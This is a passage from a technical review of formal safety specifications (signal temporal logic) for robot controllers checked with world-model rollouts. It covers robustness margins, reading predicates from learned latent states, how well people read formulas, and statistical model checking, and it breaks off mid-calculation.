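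Chevallier and colleagues point out that the choice of sample times can also change whether a formula is true for the same underlying motion. If the 2.0 s sample is deleted from the warehouse rollout, the robot appears safer under the distance rule, whose value rises from 0.4 to 0.7 because the closest approach is missing. It also appears to violate the slowing rule, whose value falls from 0.1 to −0.1 because the remaining samples between 1.0 s and 2.0 s are all too fast. If a window contains no samples, "always" is true by definition and "eventually" is false.

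Fainekos and Pappas use the robustness value to rule out violations between samples. If the signal cannot move by more than this value between two samples, it cannot break an "always" rule there. Rules with deadlines also need enough samples inside their time windows.

In the warehouse, the distance would have to change by less than 0.4 m in each half second, which limits the relative speed to 0.8 m/s. The rollout exceeds this limit from the start, since the gap closes at 1.2 m/s for the first second and a half. With the same margin and a prediction every 0.1 s, the limit would be 4 m/s, which is enough for a worker walking towards the robot. A world model with fixed time steps makes no predictions between those steps, so the bound on movement has to come from another source, such as the robot's top speed and an assumption about how fast people move in the aisle.

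### Smooth versions for training

Engineers can raise the robustness value to improve a path or a controller, or lower it to search for failures. Both are easier with gradients, which measure how the value responds to a small change in each entry of the trajectory. The minimum and maximum operations used to compute robustness give poor gradients. In the warehouse example, the overall robustness of 0.1 depends only on the speed at 2.0 s, so a small change to any of the rollout's other eleven numbers has no effect. Where two entries tie, the derivative may not exist.

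GradSTL replaces the maximum of a and b with γ ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ)) and the minimum with −γ ln(e^(−a/γ) + e^(−b/γ)), where γ is a positive smoothing parameter. Both a and b then affect the result, which approaches the ordinary maximum or minimum as γ shrinks toward zero.

Smoothing also introduces errors. Suppose the robot drives at 0.6 m/s at all three samples in its one-second window, so "slow" has the value −0.1 at each. The exact maximum is −0.1, which is a violation, but the smooth maximum with γ = 0.1 is about +0.01, which looks like a pass. Chevallier and colleagues prove soundness only in the limit as γ goes to zero, so engineers who train with a smooth version should still use the exact one for the final check.

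As printed, their recursive formula also puts the time until the window opens into the same minima and maxima as the margins, so it compares seconds with metres. For an "always" rule whose window opens immediately, and a robot that starts 0.3 m from the worker and is safe afterwards, the formula without smoothing gives 0 where the standard definition gives −0.2. This does not contradict the soundness theorem, which leaves zero undecided, but the size of the value is no longer the margin that Fainekos and Pappas defined.

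GradSTL's main advance is handling nested operators, "until" and irregular sample times together. Two earlier differentiable tools, STLCG and STLCG++, assume evenly spaced samples. In the case study, a medical robot has 50 s to collect medicine from a cabinet, give it to a patient in bed and return to its dock. It must spend 5 s at the cabinet and 5 s at the bedside, avoid the furniture and keep to a speed limit.

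The starting path was a series of straight lines, some of which passed through furniture. It had fifty sample points, spaced more densely where the risk was higher. After 500 optimisation steps, the path satisfied the specification. The test adjusted a single path in a room with a known layout and involved no controller, so it gives little evidence of anything except that the gradients work.

### Scoring controllers from the outside

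A regulator may have to judge a robot without access to its software. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), previously called SAFE-SMART, proposes doing this with robustness values. The regulator writes safety rules in STL, collects rollouts and calculates a value for each rule on each rollout. The regulator reports to the designer the share of rollouts that pass, the average and worst values, and the average value among failures. The designer then changes the training rewards and retrains the controller.

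They tried this on a controller for the racing game *Mario Kart* and on one that steers a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, around obstacles. One racing rule uses "until": after starting a sharp turn, the kart must not accelerate until the turn has levelled out. A TurtleBot rule resembles the warehouse one, since a robot that comes within 0.5 m of an obstacle must move away within 50 time steps. The results before and after retraining were:

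| Rule | Rollouts that pass (%) | Average value | Worst value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kart: speed limit | 30 → 83 | −0.13 → 10.08 | −12 → −10 |
| Kart: stay on track | 8 → 99 | −17.4 → 0.8 | −19 → −19 |
| Kart: wait to accelerate | 87 → 95 | −0.06 → 0.55 | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| TurtleBot: no sharp turns | 9 → 36 | −0.01 → −0.005 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| TurtleBot: finish in time | 18 → 54 | −0.40 → −0.14 | −1.66 → −0.88 |
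| TurtleBot: don't linger near obstacles | 45 → 67 | 0.02 → 0.1 | −0.23 → −0.22 |

Pass rates and average values rose for all six rules, but the worst value did not change for three of them. The retrained kart stayed on the track in 99% of rollouts, but its one kind of failure was as bad as before. For "wait to accelerate", failures became rarer but worse on average, as the mean value among failing rollouts fell from −1.56 to −2.13.

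The paper reports an average gain in pass rates of 43.8 percentage points, but its tables give 39.5. The difference comes from the rule against sharp turns, for which a caption lists a gain of 53 points but the table shows 27.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the STL feedback. The first TurtleBot controller was deliberately under-trained, and the second had a few hundred extra training episodes as well as new rewards. Sakano and colleagues did not train a comparison controller for the same number of extra episodes with the old rewards. The abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth driving on a physical TurtleBot, but that figure matches the simulated gain, and the account of the physical trials only describes a smoother path.

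The stay-on-track rule's predicate has no natural scale, because "on the track" is a category. The worst value and the average among failures are both −19, before and after retraining, so the value adds no information beyond "fail". Sakano and colleagues warn that values are not comparable across formulas, and they interpret each rule separately. But their overall safety score is a weighted sum across rules, so the scaling problem returns unless the weights also convert the units.

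The average margin over many rollouts can hide a rare disaster, and the worst margin among 100 rollouts depends heavily on which 100 were drawn. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann et al., 2022) recommends risk measures that lie between the average and the worst case. One is value-at-risk, which can be the margin that only the worst 5% of rollouts fall below. Another is conditional value-at-risk, the average margin over that worst 5%. For a delivery robot, either would be more informative than the overall average, because injuries rarely happen in ordinary rollouts.

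### Whether people can read the formulas

A robustness value is useful only to the extent that its formula expresses the intended requirement, and someone has to decide whether it does. Researchers often assume that people can do this because formulas have precise meanings. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people.

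Sixty-two adults, some of whom knew formal methods, took part in an experiment. Each saw 30 positions from a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with an STL specification for the blue team's moves. For each position, participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan satisfying it would win, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether it allowed a losing plan.

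Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. They also leaned towards approval. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose. Approving a faulty specification is the worse error in a safety check, because the fault then goes uncorrected.

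The format varied from question to question, so a participant might read one specification as a formula, another as indented English and another as a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. Those more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28), but the 13 who knew the field best were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

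Judging a specification is harder than judging one trajectory, because the reader must consider every trajectory the formula allows. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman and colleagues gave students and researchers with LTL training the easier task of deciding whether a trace satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy, though participants again had more trouble when the correct answer was no. Even these trained readers often misunderstood "eventually" and "until".

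A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. The 55 adults in the study played a similar game with ten specifications each and only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group just answered. The other two groups had to draw three winning trajectories before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked that each drawn trajectory satisfied the specification.

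| Group | Accuracy (%) | Average time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62 | 20 |
| Draw trajectories, no feedback | 66 | 36 |
| Draw trajectories, with feedback | 67 | 40 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but drawing trajectories took almost twice as long, or longer. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not show an improvement over the earlier 45%, because the new test had fewer possible answers and Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who gave up. Without feedback, 34% of the drawn trajectories broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy.

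Both experiments used an artificial game, a single session and mostly novices. A safety engineer who has worked with one robot for years might do much better. Still, the specifications were short compared with those for real robots, and the experts' misplaced confidence is a bad sign for any process that relies on an expert to approve a formula by reading it.

### Translating requirements and checking them with examples

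Language models can write the formulas, but someone still has to check them. Zhan and colleagues could count the errors in their models' LTL translations by comparing them with reference formulas, but an engineer with a new requirement has no reference formula. STL also adds thresholds and deadlines, so a translation can have the right structure but a wrong number. One English rule may also have several faithful encodings with different robustness values. Sakano and colleagues translated their rules by hand and list ambiguous translation by human regulators as a limitation.

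Showing people example trajectories is probably a better way to check a formula than asking them to read it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which expresses dangerous traffic situations as STL formulas, describes a tool for this called STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, looks at example signals, and revises the formula where it differs from what they intended. The paper's authors, who have backgrounds in logic, found the tool useful for refining their own formulas, but they report this as experience, not as the result of a controlled test.

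Hurley and colleagues suggest using robustness values to choose the examples. A trajectory that only just satisfies the specification is likely to be an edge case, so software could generate a varied set of such trajectories for a person to inspect. For the distance rule, the warehouse manager would see a robot passing 0.51 m from a worker and judge whether this is acceptable. One participant in their study had independently used a similar approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification allowed this.

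In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) go further by not showing the user formulas at all. Their program keeps a list of candidate LTL formulas over finite trajectories. It picks two that fit the user's answers so far and finds a trajectory that satisfies only one of them. The user then says whether that trajectory is acceptable, and each answer eliminates at least one candidate.

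In one example, a service robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. A weaker candidate formula requires only that every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery. The sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies the weaker formula but violates the intended one, so rejecting that sequence rules out the weaker formula. The program found the intended formula after 16 labelled trajectories with one hint in plain English, and after 20 without the hint.

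The program identified all 36 target formulas when it compared all the remaining candidates, and on average it needed fewer than seven questions beyond an initial ten labelled trajectories. But a simulated teacher gave all the answers, so the experiments do not measure how often people would mislabel a trajectory. The method also learns only the order of events, so a warehouse manager would still have to choose the half metre and the one second, and a trajectory at 0.49 m looks much like one at 0.51 m.

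## Predicates read from learned states

The warehouse formulas refer to a distance and a speed, which latent world models and video models do not output directly. Evaluating "distance ≥ 0.5 m" on their rollouts requires a function that takes the latent state or the frame and returns a distance, or at least a yes or no. If that function returns 0.6 m when the worker is 0.4 m away, the software will treat the condition as true when it is false, even if it evaluates the formula correctly.

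Engineers can decode the latent state into physical variables, train a small network to read one quantity from it, measure how close it is to the latent states of reference images, or use a classifier or vision-language model to label the frames.

### Decoding to physical variables

The most direct solution is to train the world model to output the quantities that the specification mentions. The ANYmal network of Li and colleagues already does this, because it predicts robot measurements. In a latent model, engineers can add an output for the distance to the worker and train it with the rest of the model. Training then penalises latent states that don't retain the distance. This requires the true distance for every training recording, for instance from a laser scanner. Engineers also have to choose the quantities before training, so adding a rule about forklifts later would mean retraining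 the model.

Decoding to an image needs no such labels, but someone still has to measure the distance in the image. The worker may also be missing from the image, even if the decoder reconstructs images well on average. In a frame of 224 × 224 pixels, a distant worker 10 pixels wide and 20 tall covers 0.4% of the area, so a decoder that minimises average pixel error can omit him and barely increase that error.

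Some recent models have no image decoder. *LeWorldModel* (2026) is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the next latent state without reconstructing the next image. It mainly learns features that help prediction, which keeps it small (15 million parameters) and makes planning up to 48 times faster. But a feature that matters for safety can contribute little to prediction. For example, whether a motionless shape in the aisle is a box or a seated person may hardly change the next few predictions.

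### Probes trained on latent states

A probe is a small network that engineers train after the world model is finished. It learns to predict labelled values of one quantity from the latent states of recordings, while the world model's weights stay fixed. A new rule then needs only a new probe. But a probe can't recover information that the latent state has lost.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how probe errors affect a safety rule. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide, and the centre cell is normally forbidden. They wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic, which expresses obligations, permissions and exceptions (for example, a green sign permits entry to the centre). This is not a temporal logic, but it raises the same problem because the predicate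 "the cube is in the centre cell" must also be read from latent states.

The planner receives a camera image and the arm's joint readings, but not the cube's position. At each step it grows a tree of candidate plans up to three pushes long. DINO-WM predicts the latent state after each push, a probe converts this state into the cube's x and y coordinates, and the law-abiding agent discards any push that appears to leave the cube in a forbidden position. The arm executes the first push of the chosen plan, and then the planner starts again. An oracle agent uses the same rules and planner but takes true positions from the simulator. Each agent completed 400 runs, and a run counted as lawful only if no part of the cube entered an illegal cell.

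| Agent | Lawful runs (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores the law | about 11 |
| Law-abiding, using the probe | 64.7 |
| Law-abiding, using the probe and a 0.04 cushion | 88.7 |
| Law-abiding, using true positions (oracle) | 93 |

The 28-point gap between the probe and the oracle comes from relying on learned perception. The 7% of oracle runs that still broke the law did so for other reasons, such as the limits of the planner.

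The median error was 1.9 cm and the mean was 3.1 cm, but one in ten errors exceeded 6.7 cm (half a cell) and one in a hundred exceeded 19 cm (more than a whole cell). These figures combine DINO-WM's prediction error with the probe's reading error, so it is hard to know how much a better probe alone would help.

The cushion enlarges the cube's footprint when the planner checks a push. Its value is printed without a unit but is presumably in metres, like the other lengths. In STL terms, the planner requires a robustness value of at least 0.04 instead of just a positive one. More runs also reached the goal with the cushion, because in this environment breaking the law can turn the sign red, which stops the cube. A cushion can't cover the rare large errors, because adding 19 cm around a 9 cm cube would leave no legal position on a grid 40 cm wide.

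Errors also produced false reports of violations. One rule requires a cube in the forbidden centre to leave it. This duty arose 129 times for the law-abiding agent, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. The lawfulness score does not account for these needless repairs.

Even with perfect perception, somebody has to decide what "in the cell" means. Waldner and colleagues rescored the law-abiding agent's 400 runs on the centre-cell rule alone, without rerunning anything:

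| When the rule applies | Cube's centre must stay out (%) | Whole footprint must stay out (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Along the whole path | 94.8 | 65.5 |
| Only at the frames the planner sees | 97.8 | 83.3 |

The same behaviour satisfies the rule in 65.5% or 97.8% of runs, depending on the encoding. The rows differ because of gaps between samples again, since a cube can clip a corner of the forbidden cell during a push and come to rest outside it. The warehouse rule is ambiguous in the same way, because the half metre could be measured from the robot's centre or its bumper, and to the worker's chest or his outstretched hand. The paper recommends issuing each rule with the measurement it was written for, which seems a minimum requirement for a safety specification.

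### Distances to reference embeddings

Probes and detectors need a named quantity. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, object that each one adds its own calibration errors and that each new concept may need another module. In their Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), an engineer instead supplies reference images of a situation, such as "the gripper is not holding the object". An encoder turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and similar scenes should get nearby vectors.

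An ETL predicate consists of a set of target embeddings, a distance function d, an operation for combining several distances (such as the minimum), a comparison (such as ≤) and a threshold ε. In the usual case, for a current embedding z,

δ(z) = the smallest d(z, g) over all targets g,

and the predicate holds if δ(z) ≤ ε. Its robustness value is ε − δ(z). "And", "always", "eventually" and "until" then work much as they do in LTL and STL.

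The paper's numerical example checks G(not holding) over four steps with ε = 0.409:

| Step | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance δ(z) to the nearest target | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Robustness value 0.409 − δ(z) | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.018 |

"Always" takes the minimum, so the formula's value is −0.018, which is a violation. (The paper gives −0.019, probably because the distances were rounded first.) The gripper has in fact grasped the object at step 15, but the verdict depends heavily on ε. Setting ε to 0.40 would have flagged a violation one step earlier, and setting it to 0.43 would have missed the grasp.

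If d is the Euclidean distance, shifting an embedding by some amount changes δ by at most that amount. The safety-margin guarantee of Fainekos and Pappas therefore applies to sequences of embeddings. But the margin is in embedding units, and converting 0.082 into centimetres requires further measurements. Distance to a reference image also depends on everything the encoder represents. The embedding of a photograph of a robot too close to a worker in a bright vest may be far from that of the same scene with a dark jacket and poor light.

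Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold from labeled recordings in one of two ways. The first tries every distance in the recordings and keeps the threshold with the best F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The second uses conformal prediction, which derives a probabilistic guarantee from held-out data. For each of n recorded trajectories, it finds the largest distance among the frames in which the predicate is true. It sorts these n distances from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 40 trajectories and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 37th smallest distance. For a new trajectory from the same source as the recordings, the probability is then at least 90% that the predicate will detect every frame in which it should be true.

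This guarantee limits missed detections but not false ones, so its value for safety depends on what the predicate describes. If the predicate names a hazard, such as "close to the worker", a generous threshold is cautious. If it names something that must stay true, such as "the gripper holds the glass", a generous threshold can hide the moment the glass slips. Engineers would then do better to calibrate a predicate for "the glass has slipped".

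The most controlled test used a simulated car and the encoder of a Dreamer-based world model. The software compared ETL predicates with predicates on the car's true position:

| Predicate | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Agreement (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached goal A | best F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98.6 |
| Reached goal A | conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 | 98.5 |
| Near obstacle C | best F1 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 96.5 |
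| Near obstacle C | conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 | 96.5 |

Precision is the share of positive readings that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the predicate detects. Judging from the figures, the car was at goal A in only about 5% of frames, so a predicate that always returned "no" would also have high agreement, about 95%. The conformal threshold raised recall for the goal, as intended, but recall fell slightly for the obstacle, the only hazard in the test. ETL got the order of two goals right in every test run.

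On three simulated manipulation tasks, ETL averaged an F1 score of 0.817 with the best-F1 threshold, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two other embedding-based methods. Its score ranged from 0.961 for picking and placing an object to 0.593 for sorting blocks. On five real-robot recordings, ETL averaged 0.813, while a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, averaged 0.390. That comparison is weak evidence against vision-language models in general, because Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024. ETL got the order of events wrong in one of the five recordings, where different phases of the task had overlapping embeddings.

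Waldner and colleagues comment that ETL shifts the grounding problem rather than removing it. They have a point, because both ways of setting the threshold need frames with ground-truth labels, just as a probe does. They prefer named predicates because an auditor can trace a wrong verdict to the predicate that caused it. ETL's advantage is that the labels only have to set one threshold per predicate, and an engineer can add a new concept with a few photographs.

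### Classifiers and vision-language models

A classifier can learn the predicate directly, without first estimating a physical quantity. *SafeDojo* (2026), a system that trains robot controllers inside a video world model, uses two such classifiers. One estimates from each generated frame whether the task has succeeded. The other takes the current latent state and the next eight planned actions, and returns the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. Its training data came from 750 simulated runs with collisions and 750 without for each group of tasks.

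*SafeDojo* evaluated both classifiers on the world model's own generated inputs, which is the right test for predicates on rollouts. The contact classifier's ROC-AUC was between 91% and 97%, meaning that it scores a random step with contact above a random step without contact at least 91% of the time. ROC-AUC doesn't give the error rate at a particular threshold, which a formula needs. The ROC-AUC was lowest on the longest tasks, and the paper warns that the world model's errors may accumulate over long rollouts.

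Because the labels were only "contact" or "no contact", the classifier does not measure how near the arm came to an obstacle. An engineer could still write "contact probability < 0.1" as an STL predicate, but its robustness value would be a margin in the classifier's confidence, not in distance. An arm that passes 1 cm from an obstacle and one that passes 30 cm away could both get a probability near zero.

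A vision-language model needs no training for the particular predicate, because an engineer can simply ask it a question about the frames. Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, combined such questions with formal checking. Their method, NeuS-V, grades how well a generated video matches the text prompt that produced it:

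1. A language model converts the prompt into predicates and a temporal logic formula.
2. For each window of three frames, a vision-language model answers yes or no to "is this predicate present?", and the software uses the probability of the answer as a confidence.
3. The software adjusts the confidences with a threshold fitted on 40,000 pairs of images and captions.
4. It builds a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state is one combination of true and false predicates at one window.
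5. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, computes the probability that a path through this chain satisfies the formula.

In one window of a driving video, the confidence is 0.8 for "cyclist turns" and 0.9 for "cyclist avoids obstacle", and the other predicates are practically certain. The state in which both are true has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

This probability describes uncertainty about one fixed video, whereas a controller's satisfaction probability covers many possible rollouts. In its last step, NeuS-V scores each video by how its probability compares with those of other videos. These scores are suitable for ranking video generators, but they are no longer probabilities.

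For four video generators, NeuS-V's scores had correlations of between 0.48 and 0.62 with human ratings of how well the videos matched their prompts. Asking vision-language models about the frames without a temporal formula gave weaker correlations. The results depended heavily on the quality of the predicate reader. For one generator, the correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.29 when the reader was given single frames instead of windows of three, and to 0.15 with a different vision-language model. Vision-language models have improved considerably since 2024, so the absolute numbers are out of date, but even an exact model checker cannot correct a wrong answer about a frame.

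Sharan and colleagues also multiply confidences across predicates and across windows, which treats the errors as independent. Suppose a worker is visible throughout a video and the adjusted confidence is 0.99 in each of 100 windows. The computed probability of "the worker is always visible" is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

### How errors grow under "always"

The same arithmetic applies to any predicate that is slightly unreliable. Suppose a run is safe at all of its 100 steps, and a distance predicate raises a false alarm at each step with probability 1%, independently of the other steps. "Always at a safe distance" comes out true only if there is no false alarm anywhere, so the run fails with probability

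1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A controller that acts 50 times a second takes 100 steps in two seconds. To keep false alarms to 5% of safe 100-step runs, the predicate can misclassify only about one in 2,000 safe steps.

"Eventually" has the opposite weakness, because a single false positive satisfies it. If a predicate for "the robot has reached the depot" is wrongly true at 1% of steps, 63% of the runs that never get there will count as arrivals.

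Unlike false alarms, missed violations become less likely as the number of dangerous steps grows, because detecting one such step is enough to violate "always". Suppose the predicate overlooks a dangerous step with probability 10%. If the robot is too close for three steps and the errors are independent, the predicate misses all three with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for a violation that lasts a single step.

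Real errors are rarely independent, because consecutive frames look almost the same and pass through the same encoder. A reflection that confuses a probe at one step will probably confuse it at the next. The per-step error rate alone then says very little about whole runs. All of the following patterns have a false alarm at 1% of steps:

| How the errors occur in safe runs of 100 steps | Runs with a false alarm (%) |
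| --- | --- |
| Exactly one false alarm in every run | 100 |
| Independently at each step | 63 |
| In blocks of 10 steps, each block entirely right or wrong | 10 |
| Entire runs right or wrong | 1 |

Persistent errors reduce the number of runs with false alarms, but they make misses much more likely. If the probe fails to register workers in dark clothing, it will probably miss all three dangerous steps, so the chance of missing the violation is close to 10% rather than one in a thousand. More rollouts of the same scene would not help, because the probe would repeat its error in each one. Waiting for two alarms in a row, a common remedy for false alarms, would reduce the 63% to about 1% if errors were independent, but would hardly help when errors last ten steps.

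In ETL's car experiment, the obstacle predicate's precision and recall imply a false alarm on about 3% of the frames in which the car was not near the obstacle. If these errors were independent, nearly every safe run of 100 steps would contain at least one. The true share is probably much lower, because many of the false alarms are likely to cluster just outside the boundary of the obstacle zone. But the published scores for this predicate count frames, not runs, so they don't show how many safe runs contain a false alarm.

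Engineers should therefore measure predicate errors on whole runs. The conformal threshold of Kapoor and colleagues does this for missed detections. It uses the hardest frame of each trajectory, so its guarantee holds however errors cluster within a trajectory. The same idea would work for false alarms. Engineers can find the smallest distance to the hazard's reference embeddings in each recorded run that stays safe, then choose a threshold below nearly all of these distances. If that threshold is lower than the one needed to catch the real hazards, no threshold will both catch them and avoid most false alarms, and the engineers need a better encoder or different reference images. Both calibrations assume that the recorded runs resemble the ones to be checked. Predicted latent states may differ from the encodings of real images, which is one way errors in predicted dynamics affect a verdict.

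### When latent states match physical variables

Probes and reference distances would be far more trustworthy if the latent state were known to represent the physical variables faithfully. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that this holds for LeJEPA under certain conditions. LeJEPA trains a JEPA encoder to give similar embeddings to related observations, such as two nearby video frames. To prevent the encoder from giving every image the same embedding, it also pushes the distribution of embeddings towards a Gaussian with independent components of equal variance.

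The theorem assumes that the true variables z are themselves independent Gaussians with variance 1, and that they change between the two observations according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two moments. The embedding must have as many entries as there are true variables, and its distribution must match the Gaussian target. Under these conditions the training loss reaches its minimum exactly when the embedding equals Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

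The proof compares linear and nonlinear encodings. One can split any function of a Gaussian variable into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts, whose correlations across the pair are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. With ρ = 0.9, the first three are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any curvature in the encoding therefore lowers the similarity within pairs, and training removes it.

Predicates can still be read from a latent state that is a rotation of the true variables. If the true variables are distance and speed in standardised units, the two entries of the latent state might be (distance + speed)/√2 and (distance − speed)/√2. A linear probe recovers the distance exactly by adding the entries and dividing by √2. A rotation also preserves Euclidean distances, so the Euclidean distance between two embeddings would equal that between the two physical states. A reference embedding would then have a clear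 physical meaning, although lighting and clothing would still affect the Euclidean distance to it if they were among the true variables.

The conditions are hard to meet. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds whose variables are independent, have the same distribution at both moments and change by a deterministic rule plus independent noise. Among these worlds, only a Gaussian distribution guarantees that the best encodings are linear. The distance between a delivery robot and a worker is unlikely to be Gaussian, since it can't be negative. It is also unlikely to be independent of the robot's speed when the controller brakes near people.

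If training is imperfect but the world is Gaussian, the guarantee weakens gradually. Let D be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, divided by 2ρ(1 − ρ), and let ε be the deviation of the embedding's covariance from the target. After the best rotation, the mean squared error is at most D + (ε + D)². With ρ = 0.9, an excess loss of 0.018 and ε = 0, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. Because this bounds an average over all states, it permits a large error in a rare state, such as one where a worker steps out from behind a shelf, even though an "always" specification must hold in rare states too.

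The most relevant experiment used images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles were sampled from a Gaussian, a linear fit from the embedding explained 95% of the variance in the angles (R² = 0.95), which still leaves a typical error of about 22% of each angle's standard deviation. When the team then trained the encoder on trajectories from a controller that had learned to reach targets, the joint angles explained at most half of the variance in the embedding.

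A probe works in the other direction, predicting the angles from the embedding. With pairs of frames eight steps apart, R² was 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other. With consecutive frames it was 0.71 and −0.03, so a linear probe could not recover the second joint's angle. A nonlinear probe might do better. The trajectories also broke several assumptions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the non-Gaussian distribution.

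Safety checks concern data from controllers pursuing a goal, which visit a narrow range of states, whereas the theory is better suited to data from something close to random exploration. Engineers could train the encoder on exploratory data and fit the probes on the controller's own runs, but few warehouses would let a robot collect exploratory data by moving at random among workers.

The size of the latent state also matters. In a test with eight true variables, encoders with fewer than eight latent entries kept some variables (or combinations of them) nearly intact and largely lost the rest. Klindt and colleagues do not establish which ones survive. If the worker's position is lost, no probe, threshold or formula can recover it.

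The theorem covers the encoder of one training method and does not establish how well a model predicts the effects of actions. It does not apply to Dreamer or DINO-WM, which have different training objectives. For those models, the only evidence that a predicate is right comes from comparing its readings with measured physical values, ideally on predicted latent states and in the dangerous situations the specification is about.

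## Estimating the probability of satisfaction from rollouts

Once software can evaluate the predicates on each rollout, the share of rollouts that satisfy the specification estimates the probability of satisfaction. Statistical model checking attaches a stated confidence to this estimate. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons introduced it in 2002 for systems with too many states to examine one by one. It suits world models because it only requires running them. A video generator needs no more rollouts than a two-variable model of a warehouse aisle, although each rollout takes far more computation.

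### What the probability refers to

The satisfaction probability is p = Pr(ξ satisfies φ), where φ is the specification and ξ is a random rollout of the controller. To generate a rollout, engineers draw a start state, for instance from the warehouse's logs of encounters with workers, and may add disturbances such as a patch of wet floor. The world model then samples each prediction from a distribution, and some controllers also choose their actions at random. A claim about p holds only for the distributions used. For example, adding a thousand starts in empty aisles raises p even though the controller has not changed.

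*Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (Salamati, Soudjani and Zamani, 2020) points out that the verdict on a random rollout is a Bernoulli variable, equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, while the robustness value is a random real number. The paper also separates noise in the system, which p accounts for, from uncertainty about the model's parameters. It measures the latter by the Bayesian confidence that the true parameters are among those for which p is high enough.

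Suppose an engineer trains ten networks on the same recordings and picks one at random for each rollout. In nine of them the controller never breaks the requirement, and in the tenth it breaks it in 1% of rollouts. Overall p is 99.9%, which meets the warehouse operator's threshold. But if the tenth network is the accurate one, the controller fails ten times as often as the operator allows. Reporting p for each network would reveal this risk.

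*Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance* (Kurtz and Lin, 2018) uses a neural network to predict an obstacle's path for a drone. Kurtz and Lin sample different paths using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They keep the same parts off for a whole path, so each path comes from a single version of the network. They then use statistical model checking to approximate the probability that the network mispredicts the obstacle's motion. They need this probability to prove a bound on the probability of a collision.

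The statistics below assume independent rollouts. A thousand rollouts of 100 steps count as 1,000 observations, not 100,000, because each step depends on the one before it. Rollouts that share a start state can also be correlated. If engineers run 100 rollouts from each of ten recorded encounters, and the outcome depends mostly on the encounter, they have little more than ten independent observations of the warehouse. Drawing a new start state for every rollout avoids this.

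### Choosing the number of rollouts in advance

Let p̂ be the share of N rollouts that pass. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often p̂ is far from p:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

To keep the probability of an error greater than ε at or below δ, engineers need N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) rollouts. For an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so N must be at least ln(40) / 0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445.

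This number is larger than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality holds for averages of any bounded quantity, whereas a verdict is always 0 or 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval is designed for such binary outcomes. Given v violations in N rollouts, its upper end is the violation probability at which v or fewer violations would occur with probability δ/2, and its lower end is the violation probability at which v or more would occur with probability δ/2. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that this interval needs at most 9,701 rollouts for the same precision and confidence.

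The Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding intervals differ much more for a controller that seldom fails. With 3 violations in 1,000 rollouts, the Clopper–Pearson interval puts the probability of satisfaction, p, between 99.13% and 99.94%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 99.7% plus or minus 4.3 percentage points, so p could be as low as 95.4%.

Even an error of 0.01 is ten times the violation probability that the warehouse operator accepts. It is more efficient to test the threshold directly. If the violation probability were q, all N rollouts would pass with probability (1 − q)^N. Engineers can rule out q = 0.001, and anything higher, at 95% confidence if this probability is at most 0.05:

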